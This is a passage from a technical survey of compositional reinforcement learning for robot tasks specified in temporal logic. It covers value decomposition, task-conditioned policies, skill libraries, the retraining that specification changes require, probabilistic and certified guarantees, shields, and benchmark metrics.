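In principle, a program could train the values one at a time, from the innermost outwards. VDPPO, the algorithm of Sharpless and colleagues, trains them all together. It is a variant of proximal policy optimisation, the source of GenZ-LTL's "clip" term.

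A companion program, valtr, rewrites the formula and turns it into a graph with a node for each value. One neural network estimates all the values, and another represents all the policies. Both receive the robot's state and a code for the current node. VDPPO collects training runs for every node and applies that node's equation (avoid, reach-avoid or reach-avoid-loop). Where the equation includes another node's value, VDPPO uses the network's current estimate, which can be badly wrong early in training. For example, if the network overestimates the robot's chances of staying out of O, the policy for reaching p learns to let the robot arrive too fast and has to unlearn this later.

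The robot starts the task at the node for the whole formula. Once it reaches a target, it switches to the node for what remains. In the two-target task, visiting q moves it to the node for F p ∧ G ¬O, and visiting p then moves it to the node for G ¬O. The current node serves as the robot's memory, much like the state of an automaton.

DOHJ-PPO, the algorithm from the dual-objective paper, also trains its values together, but each has its own network. For the simpler values, it starts training runs from states that the policy for the whole task has visited. Otherwise, the avoid policy might become good at staying safe in a part of the floor where the task never takes the robot. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues found that without these starting states, DOHJ-PPO did no better than standard methods. Separate networks take a lot of compute for long formulas. Sharpless and colleagues report that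 sharing networks between values sped up training by a factor close to the number of values, with almost the same success rate.

### When moves can fail

All of these equalities assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. With random outcomes and average scores, they become inequalities. Suppose the robot's only move takes it to q or to p with equal probability, and it then stays there. The formula F q ∨ F p is true on every run, so its average score is 1. But F q and F p each score 1 on half of the runs and −1 on the other half, so each averages 0. The rule for "or" takes the larger of these two averages and gives 0 instead of 1.

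DOHJ-PPO leaves this error in as an approximation. It averages over the policy's random actions inside the equations, and its developers show that the resulting estimates are conservative for random policies. They have no guarantee for random environments, so they tested some by adding noise to the speeds of a simulated running robot. When the robot had to reach a target and always avoid obstacles, DOHJ-PPO's best success rate with no more than moderate noise was 8 to 22 per cent above that of the next best method. At the highest noise level, all the methods did equally badly. On the task with two targets, DOHJ-PPO clearly outperformed the others at every noise level. These figures are the best results from three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

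An opponent adds a different kind of uncertainty, because the robot has to plan for the worst case instead of the average. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) studies the two-objective problem when there is an opponent, with drug dosing as an application.

### The Boolean task algebra

In 2020, Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues published a "Boolean task algebra" that combines separately learned values by taking the larger or the smaller. It covers tasks that differ only in which final states count as goals. The algebra uses values of the form Q(s, g, a), which Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall describe in *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*. Q(s, g, a) measures how good action a is in state s if the agent intends to finish in the goal state g (here a state, not a score). An agent that finishes in a goal other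 than the one it intended receives the worst possible penalty, so it learns a separate value for every goal.

The algebra combines two tasks with "or" by taking the larger of their two values for each goal, and with "and" by taking the smaller. For "not", it swaps the goals that count with those that don't. Suppose the goals are boxes, and the agent has learned the tasks "get a blue box" and "get a square box". A blue square box has a high value for both tasks, while a blue round one has a low value for "get a square box". If the agent takes the smaller value for each box and then picks the box where that value is highest, it chooses a blue square one.

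Taking the smaller value works here because both values describe the same behaviour, going to one particular box, and the tasks differ only in whether that box counts. In the corridor, the two values came from different behaviours, driving through O and standing still.

This also limits what the algebra can express. Its "q and p" means finishing in a state that is in both regions, F(q ∧ p), not visiting one region after the other. Its "not O" means finishing somewhere other than O. A robot with the task "p and not O" can start in cell 1 of the corridor, drive through O to cell 5 and succeed, as long as passing through O doesn't end the episode. The safety clause G ¬O requires the robot to avoid O at every step, so negating a goal can't express it.

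Chen and colleagues use a related negation in their method, Safe-Comp, where "not g" means reaching any of the other subgoals. They train a second set of policies to keep the robot out of forbidden regions on the way.

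## Must the policy be retrained when specifications are combined?

Suppose a robot can already reach q and then p while avoiding O, and its owner now wants it to go on to a washing station w. Whether the robot needs more training depends mainly on what its policy received as input the first time. The methods fall into four groups:

- **One policy per formula.** Reward machines, SPECTRL and ACQL train a policy for one automaton, and the policy's input includes the state of that automaton. A new formula means new training.
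- **One policy per edge.** DiRL's edge policies remain usable wherever the regions, the safe runs and the starting states stay the same.
- **A policy that takes the task as an input.** LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL train on many random tasks, so that the policy can attempt a new one zero-shot.
- **A library of skills and a planner.** Skill machines and Safe-Comp learn how to reach each region once and leave the combining to a program. GCRL-LTL works in much the same way, but keeps all its skills in one network.

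### The whole formula as input

In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) give the policy the formula itself and rewrite it after each step, as a program does when building an automaton. They call this progression. Once the robot has been to q, for example, its input changes to ¬O U p. The robot earns 1 if the formula reduces to "true" and −1 if it reduces to "false", and either result ends the episode. The formula also serves as the robot's memory. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with this input earns as much as an optimal policy that remembers the entire run.

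A graph neural network encodes the formula as a vector. It treats the formula as a tree, with each operator above the parts it joins. Every node starts with a vector for its symbol and repeatedly passes information upwards, until the top node's vector represents the whole formula. Each training episode uses a random formula. One of the two task families has more than 5 × 10³⁹ members, so nearly every test formula did not appear in training.

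Learning to read formulas and to steer a robot at the same time is slow, so Vaezipoor and colleagues first train the graph network in an environment with a single state, where each action makes one proposition true.

This reward doesn't work with the always form, because no finite run can establish that G ¬O holds. The robot can lose 1 by entering O but can never earn 1, so it has no reason to visit q or p. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) notes that this restricts LTL2Action to co-safety formulas. Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest giving the reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million.

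The argument for giving the policy the whole formula uses an example of a robot in a small building with two rooms, whose doors lock behind it. Both rooms have a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other has a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. A "myopic" policy, which receives only "go to blue", lacks the information to choose the right room and succeeds half the time. A policy that receives the whole formula can always succeed.

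### A set of automata as input

*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) presents RAD-embeddings, a method that gives the policy automata instead of a formula. If several tasks must all hold, each has its own automaton, and a graph network links them through an "AND" node. Five automata with ten states each have 50 states in total, whereas a single automaton for all five tasks could need 100,000.

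The graph network needs automata to train on, and there is no natural choice of which to use. Every path through an automaton is a series of reach-avoid steps, so Yalcinkaya and colleagues generate random series of these steps, then change a few transitions at random so that paths can branch and rejoin. The graph network trains on the resulting automata in a one-state environment like LTL2Action's, then stays fixed while the robot's policy learns to use its output.

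This division of labour lets a policy perform combinations it never practised. In LetterWorld, the grid of letters, Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained one policy only on sets of single-step tasks. It still completed about 90 per cent of tasks from the full random family, which includes multi-step tasks. Only the graph network had trained on sequences. These automata describe only tasks that end, so the method doesn't cover patrols, which continue indefinitely.

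### Subgoals as input

DeepLTL gives the policy a list of steps. It searches for every path from the current automaton state to an accepting loop and writes each path as a sequence of label sets to reach and label sets to avoid. For the until form, the sequence is "reach q, avoid O", then "reach p, avoid O". For a patrol, it repeats the loop a few times and then ends the sequence. One network encodes the sets, and a second processes the sequence from back to front because the earliest steps matter most for the next action.

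Jackermeier and Abate train this policy on random sequences, without formulas. Training starts with single targets, and the sequences become longer as the policy improves. Since the input includes later steps, the robot can choose the q region closer to p.

GCRL-LTL's policy receives only the next proposition. According to *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite that includes the method, GCRL-LTL trains a second value function after the policy. This function estimates how well the robot could pursue a new target from states on the way to the previous one. The planner then sums the negative logarithms of the values along each path through the automaton.

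Since a region k steps away has a value of about γᵏ, this sum is proportional to the total number of steps. If q is 20 steps away and p is 100 steps beyond it, while r is 50 steps away and p is 30 steps beyond it, the planner sends the robot through r. But if there are two r regions, the policy heads for whichever is easier to reach, even if p is next to the other one.

GenZ-LTL also works on one step at a time, but its policy receives the regions to avoid as well as the target. It takes both from the automaton. A label is a possible target if it moves the automaton along some accepting path, and forbidden if it moves the automaton off every accepting path. During training, the program draws a random subgoal, and when the robot completes it, draws another in the same episode.

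The number of possible subgoals grows quickly, because n propositions have 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. A direct encoding of a subgoal takes n + 2ⁿ bits, which is 20 for four propositions and 1,034 for ten. GenZ-LTL avoids this by simplifying what the robot observes. In ZoneEnv, the robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. The program passes on only the readings for the target and a merged set for everything forbidden, which contains the shortest distance in each direction:

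| Distance in metres | Left | Ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| To yellow (forbidden) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| To green (forbidden) | 3.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Merged reading | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The policy therefore learns only where to go and what to stay away from, not what yellow or green is. This requires a separate sensor reading for each label, and all the sensors must work the same way. A camera image of the whole floor doesn't meet these requirements without further processing.

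GenZ-LTL can also give up on a subgoal if the robot doesn't reach it within a time limit, which is somewhat longer than the longest time the trained policy needed for any subgoal. Guo and colleagues tested this on a task where the robot had to reach either an overlap of blue and green or a magenta region, while avoiding yellow. The blue and green regions were closer than the magenta one but didn't overlap. The other methods got stuck, while GenZ-LTL switched to magenta. The robot keeps avoiding yellow during the failed attempt, so the attempt doesn't violate the formula.

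### Libraries of skills

*Skill Machines* (2022) combines the Boolean task algebra with a reward machine. The agent first learns a basic skill for each proposition. The algebra combines these skills, and the reward machine's state determines which combination to use. In the running example, the combination would be "p and not O" once the robot has been to q. In the algebra, "not O" only concerns where the robot finishes, so the skills also account for which constraints the robot has already violated. According to *Skill Machines*, agents can then solve tasks with several stages "with little or no further learning".

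Safe-Comp, by Chen and colleagues, learns two policies for every region. The direct policy takes the shortest route there. The safe policy also learns to stay out of all other labelled regions or, if it starts inside a group of connected regions, to stay within that group. For a new task, the program starts with the direct policy, checks each next state, and switches to the safe policy if that state would break the safety clause. In a test with nine rooms, the shortest safe route took 25 steps, the combined policy took 28 and the safe policy alone took 30.

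Chen and colleagues write that this ensures "safety rules are never violated". They assume that every action always has the same result, that the environment stays exactly as it was in training, that the agent can train in a simulator, and that each proposition corresponds to a region. The claim therefore no longer applies if someone moves O after training. Even when the assumptions hold, the combined policy is safe only if the safe policy is itself safe and has no dead ends or loops.

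The check also covers only the next step. This works on a grid where the robot can stop in any cell, but for a robot that needs several metres to brake, the warning may come too late. The safe policy also doesn't learn to avoid one part of a connected group while heading for another, so Chen and colleagues advise designers to keep the regions to reach and the regions to avoid apart.

Safe-Comp's rule for "and" is also questionable. To find a place that belongs to both q and p, it adds each action's values for q and p. Suppose one action has a value of 0.9 for q and 0.1 for p, and another has 0.45 for each. Adding the values selects the first action, which leads to q alone, whereas taking the minimum would select the second.

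### Five changes to the robot's task

Suppose the robot's specification is "q, then p, always avoiding O", and that r, w and a wet patch D are propositions that the program already knows. The table shows what additional training each change requires:

| Change | One policy per formula | DiRL's edge policies | Task as input | Skill library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to w after p | All | The edge from p to w | None | None |
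| Visit either q or r before p | All | Edges to and from r | None | None |
| Also visit w, at any time | All | Edges to and from w | None | None |
| Also avoid D | All | Any edge policy that enters D too often | None | None, if the skills already treat D as something to avoid |
| Avoid a region with a new proposition | All | Any edge policy that enters it too often | Usually all | At least one new skill |

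"None" means only that the robot can attempt the task, not that it will do it well.

When each formula has its own policy, adding a target w after p gives the automaton a state that the policy has never received as input. The reward also moves from p to w, which changes the values of the existing states. With DiRL, the designer can keep the first two edge policies and train a third, starting from the states where the robot arrives at p. But the policy for reaching p was not trained to arrive in a good position for reaching w. The risk for a conditioned policy is that the new sequence is too long. It may be longer than any DeepLTL was trained on, whereas GenZ-LTL's policy still receives one ordinary subgoal at a time.

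When r is added as an alternative target on the way to p, DiRL adds edges from the start to r and from r to p, and trains them only if its search reaches them. The conditioned methods, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, need no new training but choose between the targets differently. DeepLTL compares the values of the two complete sequences. GenZ-LTL compares only the next subgoals, so it may choose r because r is closer, even if the robot can't get from r to p.

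None of SPECTRL's four constructs is an "and" for tasks, so when two tasks must both be completed, the designer has to write out the possible orders and join them with "or". If a robot must visit q and then p, and must also visit w, there are three orders, with w before q, between q and p, or after p. Two separate sequences of five targets each can interleave in 252 ways. RAD-embeddings avoids this list by keeping one automaton per task, and LTL2Action avoids it by keeping one formula with several parts.

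But conjunctions are hard for the networks when tasks include things to avoid. LTL2Action was trained on avoidance tasks with at most two parallel parts of up to three steps each. Its average reward stayed at 0.99 with sequences of up to six steps, but fell to 0.64 with up to three parallel parts. On tasks with nothing to avoid, going from four parallel parts to twelve made almost no difference. Avoidance tasks likely get harder because each additional part forbids more regions, some of which may be in the way of another part's target. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer method, with a reward of 1.0 on longer avoidance tasks and 0.743 on those with more parallel parts.

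Adding a safety clause shows the difference between edge policies and conditioned policies most clearly, because in DiRL an "ensuring" clause applies to every edge in its scope. If the designer applies "ensuring avoid D" to the whole of Jothimurugan and colleagues' task (visit q or r, then p), all four subgoals change, although the graph looks the same.

The four old policies may still be usable. The designer can test how often each one enters D and retrain only those that do so too often. But a retrained policy may bring the robot into q at a different place. The policy for the next edge would then start from unfamiliar states, so the designer has to test it again too. Removing a clause is easier, because a policy that avoids both O and D still satisfies a specification that forbids only O, though it may take unnecessary detours.

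For GenZ-LTL, the same change only enlarges the avoid set from {O} to {O, D}. The program merges the readings for the two regions, so the policy's input stays the same size. The subgoal becomes harder, though, and in Guo and colleagues' later benchmark, SpecRLBench, even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often as the number of forbidden regions grew. In Safe-Comp, the safe policies already avoid every labelled region they aren't heading for, so only the check for violations changes.

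When a specification includes a new proposition, every method first needs a labelling function that can detect it. LTL2Action gives each proposition its own input slot, so its policy has no slot for a new one. Vaezipoor and colleagues report early experiments in which descriptive features replaced the slots and the policy could handle unseen objects, but they say this needs more work.

DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each combination of true propositions, so an overlap of two regions seen in training can still be a new combination. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) addresses this by describing each step with a Boolean formula. A policy trained to achieve a and b separately can then apply what it has learned about "and" to attempt a ∧ b.

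Cloete and colleagues replace fixed propositions with predicates that take parameters, such as a position. A new place to visit is the same predicate with different parameter values, and the trained policy accepts any number of such places. A new kind of predicate, such as a limit on radiation, would still need training. GenZ-LTL's simplified observations should similarly let its policy handle a new colour without retraining, provided the robot has the same kind of distance sensor for that colour.

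Adding a region requires more retraining in Safe-Comp than the table shows. The existing direct policies still work, but the safe policies learned to avoid only the labelled regions that existed during training. They may drive through the new one, so the designer has to retrain the safe policy for every target. SpecRLBench lists adaptation to unseen propositions among the field's open problems.

### What zero-shot performance costs

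The policy has to be trained on a broad range of tasks before anyone knows which one it will need to perform. Jackermeier and Abate trained each method for 15 million steps per environment. Jothimurugan and colleagues object that multitask methods such as LTL2Action need many samples even in fairly simple environments. A robot that will only do one job probably needs less training if it is trained directly on the formula for that job.

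Most of these methods also assume a labelling function that is always right. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) relaxes this assumption by training the policy together with a network that predicts the labels from raw observations. These policies performed almost as well as policies given the true labels. But if the network fails to recognise O, the program will record a collision as safe.

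The third drawback is that the combined behaviour may be far from optimal. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In Vaezipoor and colleagues' locked rooms, a myopic policy can fail half the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GenZ-LTL is myopic, but argue that the real difficulty comes from the many combinations of propositions rather than the structure of the formula.

On four ZoneEnv formulas with short sequences, successful runs averaged 220 steps with DeepLTL and 255 with GenZ-LTL, so DeepLTL's planning ahead saved some time. On four longer formulas, they averaged 505 steps with DeepLTL and 409 with GenZ-LTL. Planning ahead didn't help once the sequences were longer than those in DeepLTL's training. But ZoneEnv is an open floor, where a poor choice of region costs time and the robot can usually recover, so these tests don't show what happens when a choice can't be undone,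 such as when a door locks behind the robot. If GenZ-LTL runs out of subgoals, it reports failure, even though another order might have worked.

### Families of related tasks

Another line of work generalises from a few tasks to others that follow the same pattern. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that moves a tower of blocks. Moving each block is a separate task with the same formula, but the pick-up point is one block lower than before and the drop-off point is one block higher. A rule that converts the policy for one block into the policy for the next could let the arm move a taller tower without training on every block.

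The rule changes the weights of the policy's neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each weight by one learned number and adds another. If those numbers are 1.1 and 0.1, for example, a weight of 2 becomes 2.3 for the next task and 2.63 for the one after that. An earlier method, GenRL, learned these numbers by trial and error on all the training tasks at once, and training became unstable as the number of tasks grew.

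Subramanian and colleagues' method, DIBS, first trains a separate "teacher" policy for each training task, then fits the rule so that the policies it generates copy the teachers' actions. Two teachers can solve similar tasks with very different weights, which no simple rule could connect, so DIBS penalises each teacher for moving far from the previous one. It also discards states where a teacher's actions are unreliable. By the researchers' measures, DIBS handled additional training tasks 3.82 times better than GenRL and generalised 6.19 times better to unseen ones.

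For longer formulas, the program splits the specification into reach-avoid steps and learns a rule for each. This is necessary because the best route can change abruptly. As the target moves right, for instance, going through q may suddenly become worse than going through r, and a smooth change in the weights can't reproduce that switch.

The training tasks always include the first and last members of the family, so the unseen tasks lie between ones the robot has practised. If a designer trains on towers of up to ten blocks, these experiments don't show whether the rule would work for the twentieth block. The fitting stage also rewards the policy for copying the teacher, not for staying out of O, so a small copying error near O could cause a collision that the teacher would have avoided.

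## What can be guaranteed about a policy assembled from parts?

A correct translation from formula to reward guarantees something only about the best policy for that reward, and training usually returns a different policy. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) points out that, except possibly in finite environments, such translations don't guarantee that the trained policy satisfies the formula with any given probability. For most formulas, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy after a fixed number of samples, so a guarantee has to come from checking the policy itself. If the policy consists of edge policies, a program can check each one and combine the results. All such guarantees assume that the labels are correct.

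### Multiplying success rates

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that when DiRL's policy follows a path ρ through the task graph, it satisfies the specification with probability at least exp(−c(ρ)), where c(ρ) is the cost of the path. DiRL defines costs so that this bound equals the product P₁P₂⋯Pₖ of the edges' success probabilities. The product is a lower bound because a run can fail an edge and still satisfy the formula. For example, if the task is to visit q or r and then p, a robot that misses q may still happen to visit r and then p.

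Small failure rates add up quickly:

| Success rate per edge | 3 edges | 10 edges | 30 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.904 | 0.740 |
| 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.599 | 0.215 |

For a bound of 0.95 over ten edges, each edge has to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

P₂ must be the second policy's success rate from the states where the first policy leaves the robot, though the edges don't have to be independent. Suppose the first policy reaches q on 90 per cent of runs, always on the side next to O. The second policy succeeds on 98 per cent of runs when tests start from all over q, but on only 70 per cent when they start from that side. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.98 gives about 0.88, but the true rate is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. DiRL avoids this mistake by measuring each edge's success rate from the states that the earlier policies reach.

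The theorem is about true probabilities, but DiRL has only estimates from test runs. Suppose an edge policy succeeds in all 300 of its tests. A policy with a true success rate of 0.99 would do that about 5 per cent of the time, so the tests show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is at least 0.99. For a path of ten such edges, the bounds must all hold at once with that confidence. A cautious calculation lowers the bound to 0.982 per edge, which guarantees a success rate of only 0.84 for the whole path. DiRL also picks the path with the best estimates, which favours edges that were lucky in testing.

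Three hundred flawless runs of the whole assembled policy would support 0.99 directly. DiRL needs the edge rates to choose a path, but a designer who wants a figure for one finished policy is better off testing it from start to finish. Neither kind of test requires equations for how the robot moves, so the method can handle fairly large systems. DiRL's largest system was a simulated robot arm with 25 state variables.

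### Contracts between subtasks

With DiRL, a designer who retrains one edge policy has to test the later ones again. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by giving every subtask a contract. From every entry state named in the contract, the policy must reach one of the named exit states within a time limit, with at least a specified probability. All exit states of one subtask must be entry states of the next, so the next contract applies no matter which policy brought the robot there.

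The contracts define a small model of the task, in which each subtask either succeeds with its minimum probability or fails permanently. Neary and colleagues prove that if every policy meets its contract, the assembled policy succeeds at least as often as this model predicts.

A contract can also limit how the robot arrives. In one test, the agent rolls a ball through a labyrinth, and an exit state must be within half a metre of a given point, with a speed of at most half a metre per second. A speed limit like this rules out the edge policy that DiRL would have selected, which reaches q too fast to stop before O.

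The program can also derive the subtask contracts from the requirement on the whole task. In a grid version of the labyrinth, the task was to reach the goal without touching lava, with a probability of at least 0.95. The shortest route took four subtasks and went through the rooms with lava. Because one move in ten went wrong, a subtask that needed a success rate of 0.97 had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The program then switched to a longer route of five subtasks and required a success rate of 0.99 from each, which gives 0.99^5 ≈ 0.951 for the whole route. After more training, the assembled policy met the target.

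However, Neary and colleagues don't fully establish that the policies meet their contracts. They run each policy 300 times from random entry states and average the results, while the contract concerns the success rate from the worst entry state. If a policy always succeeds from 95 per cent of its entry states and half the time from the rest, it averages 0.975, but its contract can guarantee only 0.5. They call these estimates rough, especially for the ball, which has four state variables and infinitely many entry states. On the grid, the predictions still matched the observed success rates closely. In another version, the agent saw the grid only through camera-like images.

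Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) provide more formal evidence in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They divide a building into rooms and train a policy for leaving each room in each direction without entering a bad state. With each policy, they also learn a small finite model of the room, with a PAC bound on the error in the policy's estimated value. A planner then uses these models to choose a route. The rooms' dynamics can be unknown as long as there is a simulator. They tested the method on a grid with moving obstacles, where an ordinary learner never found a way to the target. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) adds cases with visual inputs.

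### A certificate for every starting state

With equations for the robot's movement, a program can prove a bound for every starting state instead of sampling some of them. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, do this with a function V called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It assigns a number to every state and has to meet four conditions, for some λ above 1 and some ε above 0:

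- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, one more step lowers V by at least ε on average.

If such a function exists, the robot reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

In one example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a row of four cells. In cells 1 and 2, its policy directs it towards p, but on one move in ten it slips one cell towards O instead.

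| Cell | 0 (p) | 1 (start) | 2 | 3 (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 1 | 9 | 71 |
| Average V after one step | | 0.9 | 8 | |

All four conditions hold with λ = 70 and ε = 0.1, so the policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/70, or 0.986. The exact probability is about 0.989.

In the proof, V behaves like the money of a gambler whose games are never better than fair. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-70 chance of ever holding 70, and the robot can't enter O unless V reaches 70. The robot also can't wander forever, because V would keep falling by ε on average and eventually become negative. So with probability 1, the run ends in p or reaches a state where V is at least λ.

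For a continuous system, one neural network represents V and another represents the policy. A checking program tests the conditions on a grid of points, with a margin that covers the gaps between them, and returns every failing point for more training. The program needs the equations of motion, the distribution of the noise, a bounded state space and a limit on how fast the dynamics can change from one state to the next. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six, so the method is restricted to small systems.

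On three small tasks (a two-dimensional system, a pendulum and collision avoidance), Žikelić and colleagues certified success probabilities of 90 to 93 per cent. They could certify nothing when they started from poorly trained policies and kept them fixed. When the program could also adjust the policy, it certified success probabilities of 96.7 per cent on the two-dimensional system and 80.9 per cent on collision avoidance, but it still failed on the pendulum.

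### Certificates along a path

A certificate can serve as a contract because it covers every starting state of its edge. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train and certify a policy for each edge of a SPECTRL task graph and multiply the bounds. They also prove a tighter bound for each edge, because V can rise only a limited amount in one step and so takes time to reach λ. With typical values from their tests and λ = 100, the tighter bound is 0.9987 instead of 0.99.

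The test used a floor of nine rooms, with random noise in every step and a state of just two position coordinates. A policy trained on the undivided task sometimes hit a wall, and the program couldn't certify any bound for it. With the task divided, the program certified a route of three edges, with bounds of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent for the edges and 33.0 per cent for the whole route.

That figure is a lower bound, so the policy may do much better. None of the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the three policies entered an unsafe area. But a designer who needs a proven bound of 95 per cent doesn't have one, even for a floor that a robot can cross in three stages.

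Abate and colleagues suggest an easier way to get certificates. A learner already estimates a value function, which rises as the robot gets closer to its reward, so subtracting it from a constant gives a function that falls as a certificate must. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step in p, stays there once it arrives, and γ = 0.9. The value is 10 in p and 9, 8.1 and 7.29 at one, two and three steps away. Subtracting each value from 10 gives 2.71, 1.9 and 1 on the way to p, and 0 in p. Abate and colleagues prove that this works for any LTL formula under suitable rewards, if the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and, roughly, doesn't take too long on average to reach the rewarded states. A program still has to check the result, because a learned value function is only approximate. Their experiments used finite grids, where they could compute the values exactly.

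### Finitely many checks for an endless run

Multiplying success probabilities gives no useful guarantee for a patrol that never ends. If each lap succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the bound is 0.37 after 100 laps and approaches 0 as the laps continue. In *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, Wang and Zhu therefore require every edge policy to succeed with certainty. Their method, VEL-∞, adds a "repeat" construct to SPECTRL so the task graph can contain loops.

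Each edge has a precondition and a postcondition, which are sets of states. A program proves that from every state in the first set, the policy ends up in the second after a fixed number of steps and obeys the safety clause on the way. On the straight track, with q from 0 to 2 and p from 5 to 7, suppose the program proves two facts:

- From anywhere in q, the first policy ends between 5.5 and 6.5 without entering O.
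- From anywhere between 5.5 and 6.5, the second policy ends between 0.5 and 1.5 without entering O.

The second policy ends inside q, where the first one can take over again. By induction, the robot can go back and forth forever, and two checks cover infinitely many laps. If the second policy could end anywhere between 0.5 and 2.2, the loop wouldn't close, because the program has proved nothing about a first policy that starts at 2.2. (For a robot that coasts, the sets would also have to limit its speed.)

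To prove such facts, the program computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. The set is slightly too large at each step, which makes the proof conservative, but over a long task the excess can build up until the proof fails. Splitting the task into short edges limits this buildup.

Neural networks are hard to analyse in this way. Wang and Zhu first train one with ordinary reinforcement learning and then fit a simpler policy to it, whose action at each time step is a linear function of the state. In their nine-room test, the network for one edge ran into a wall, while the simpler policies passed the check for the whole loop.

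A guarantee that holds with certainty requires stronger assumptions than a probabilistic one. The designer must know the equations of motion, which can contain only polynomials, trigonometric functions and ordinary arithmetic. Disturbances must also stay within known limits, and the proof no longer holds if even one gust exceeds them. VEL-∞ produced verified policies for all eight test tasks. The largest task had six state variables and involved a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane.

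### Shields

A shield is a monitor that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a violation. The guarantee comes from the shield, so the policy can be any network, however badly trained. The same shield can run during every edge and after the last one, so a guarantee that holds in every case doesn't weaken as the task gets longer.

The shield needs a model of how actions change the state, but only for the parts of the state that matter for safety. It doesn't need the reward or the location of p. It must predict far enough ahead to leave the robot room to brake.

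One common design keeps a simple backup policy, such as full braking, and switches to it when the main policy's action might be unsafe. Safe-Comp switches to its safe policy in a similar way, but its check covers only one step. Some shields for noisy systems guarantee only that each action is safe with high probability, and Žikelić and colleagues object that the risk of failure accumulates over many steps. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only about 0.37.

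Ambadkar (2026), in a thesis summary also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, writes that exact shields, which compute the safe actions symbolically, don't scale to large systems. Two of Ambadkar's methods learn the model from data instead. SPARKD adds variables to the state description so that the robot's movement becomes approximately linear, which lets the shield find the safe action closest to the policy's choice by solving a small optimisation problem. RAMPS looks several steps ahead and allows for errors in the model. If the model predicts position 7.8 and may be off by 0.3, the robot could end up at 8.1, inside O, so the shield changes the action.

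The error bound also comes from data, so the guarantee fails if the model's error exceeds that bound somewhere the robot has rarely been. Ambadkar reports that RAMPS "significantly reduces" violations, which is weaker than ruling them out. The summary doesn't list the systems on which either shield was tested.

Like a hard constraint, a cautious shield can keep the robot from reaching p if the only route there passes close to O. The bound on the whole task depends on the edge policies' success rates, so a designer who adds a shield to trained edge policies has to measure those rates again with the shield on.

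## How well do the policies perform in tests?

In a test run of a finite task, the robot completes the task, breaks the safety clause, or runs out of time. The rates of these three outcomes add up to 1, and a reader needs at least two of them to judge a policy, because a robot that never moves has a violation rate of zero. For one formula with four targets in ZoneEnv, the simulated floor with coloured regions, Guo and colleagues measured a violation rate of 2 per cent for RAD-embeddings and 12 per cent for DeepLTL. However, RAD-embeddings ran out of time on 36 per cent of runs, against 10 per cent for DeepLTL, and some of those unfinished runs might have ended in a forbidden region if they had continued.

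Average step counts can also mislead, because they cover only successful runs. On unfamiliar formulas in LetterWorld, the grid of letters, Guo and colleagues report an average of 18 steps for LTL2Action and 31 for RAD-embeddings. But LTL2Action completed only 1 per cent of its runs, compared with 79 per cent for RAD-embeddings. Its few successes were probably runs where the letters happened to lie close together.

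An endless task has no successful runs to count, so researchers report the violation rate and how often the robot makes progress, such as how many patrol rounds it completes. The violation rate depends on how long the test lasts. If the risk stays constant over time, a policy that breaks the safety clause in 4 per cent of test runs would break it in about a third of runs that are ten times as long.

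### Policies trained for one specification

Early tests of compositional methods measured how much training a long task needs. For DiRL, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues found that the number of samples grew roughly in proportion to the size of the task graph, while the methods they compared it with stalled on short tasks. This fits DiRL's design, which splits a path of ten edges into ten small problems and solves them one after another. A learner that earns a reward only for the whole task has to complete all ten steps by luck before it learns anything. If an untrained robot has a one in ten chance of completing each step, it completes all ten on about one run in ten billion.

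Sharpless and colleagues tested VDPPO on much longer chains. A simulated vehicle with momentum had to visit targets in a fixed order without hitting any buildings, and VDPPO managed up to 128 targets reliably. They compared it with four other methods:

- LCRL, an older learner that adds an automaton to the state
- TL-MPPI, a planner that tries out random sequences of actions
- ordinary proximal policy optimisation, with the robustness score as its reward
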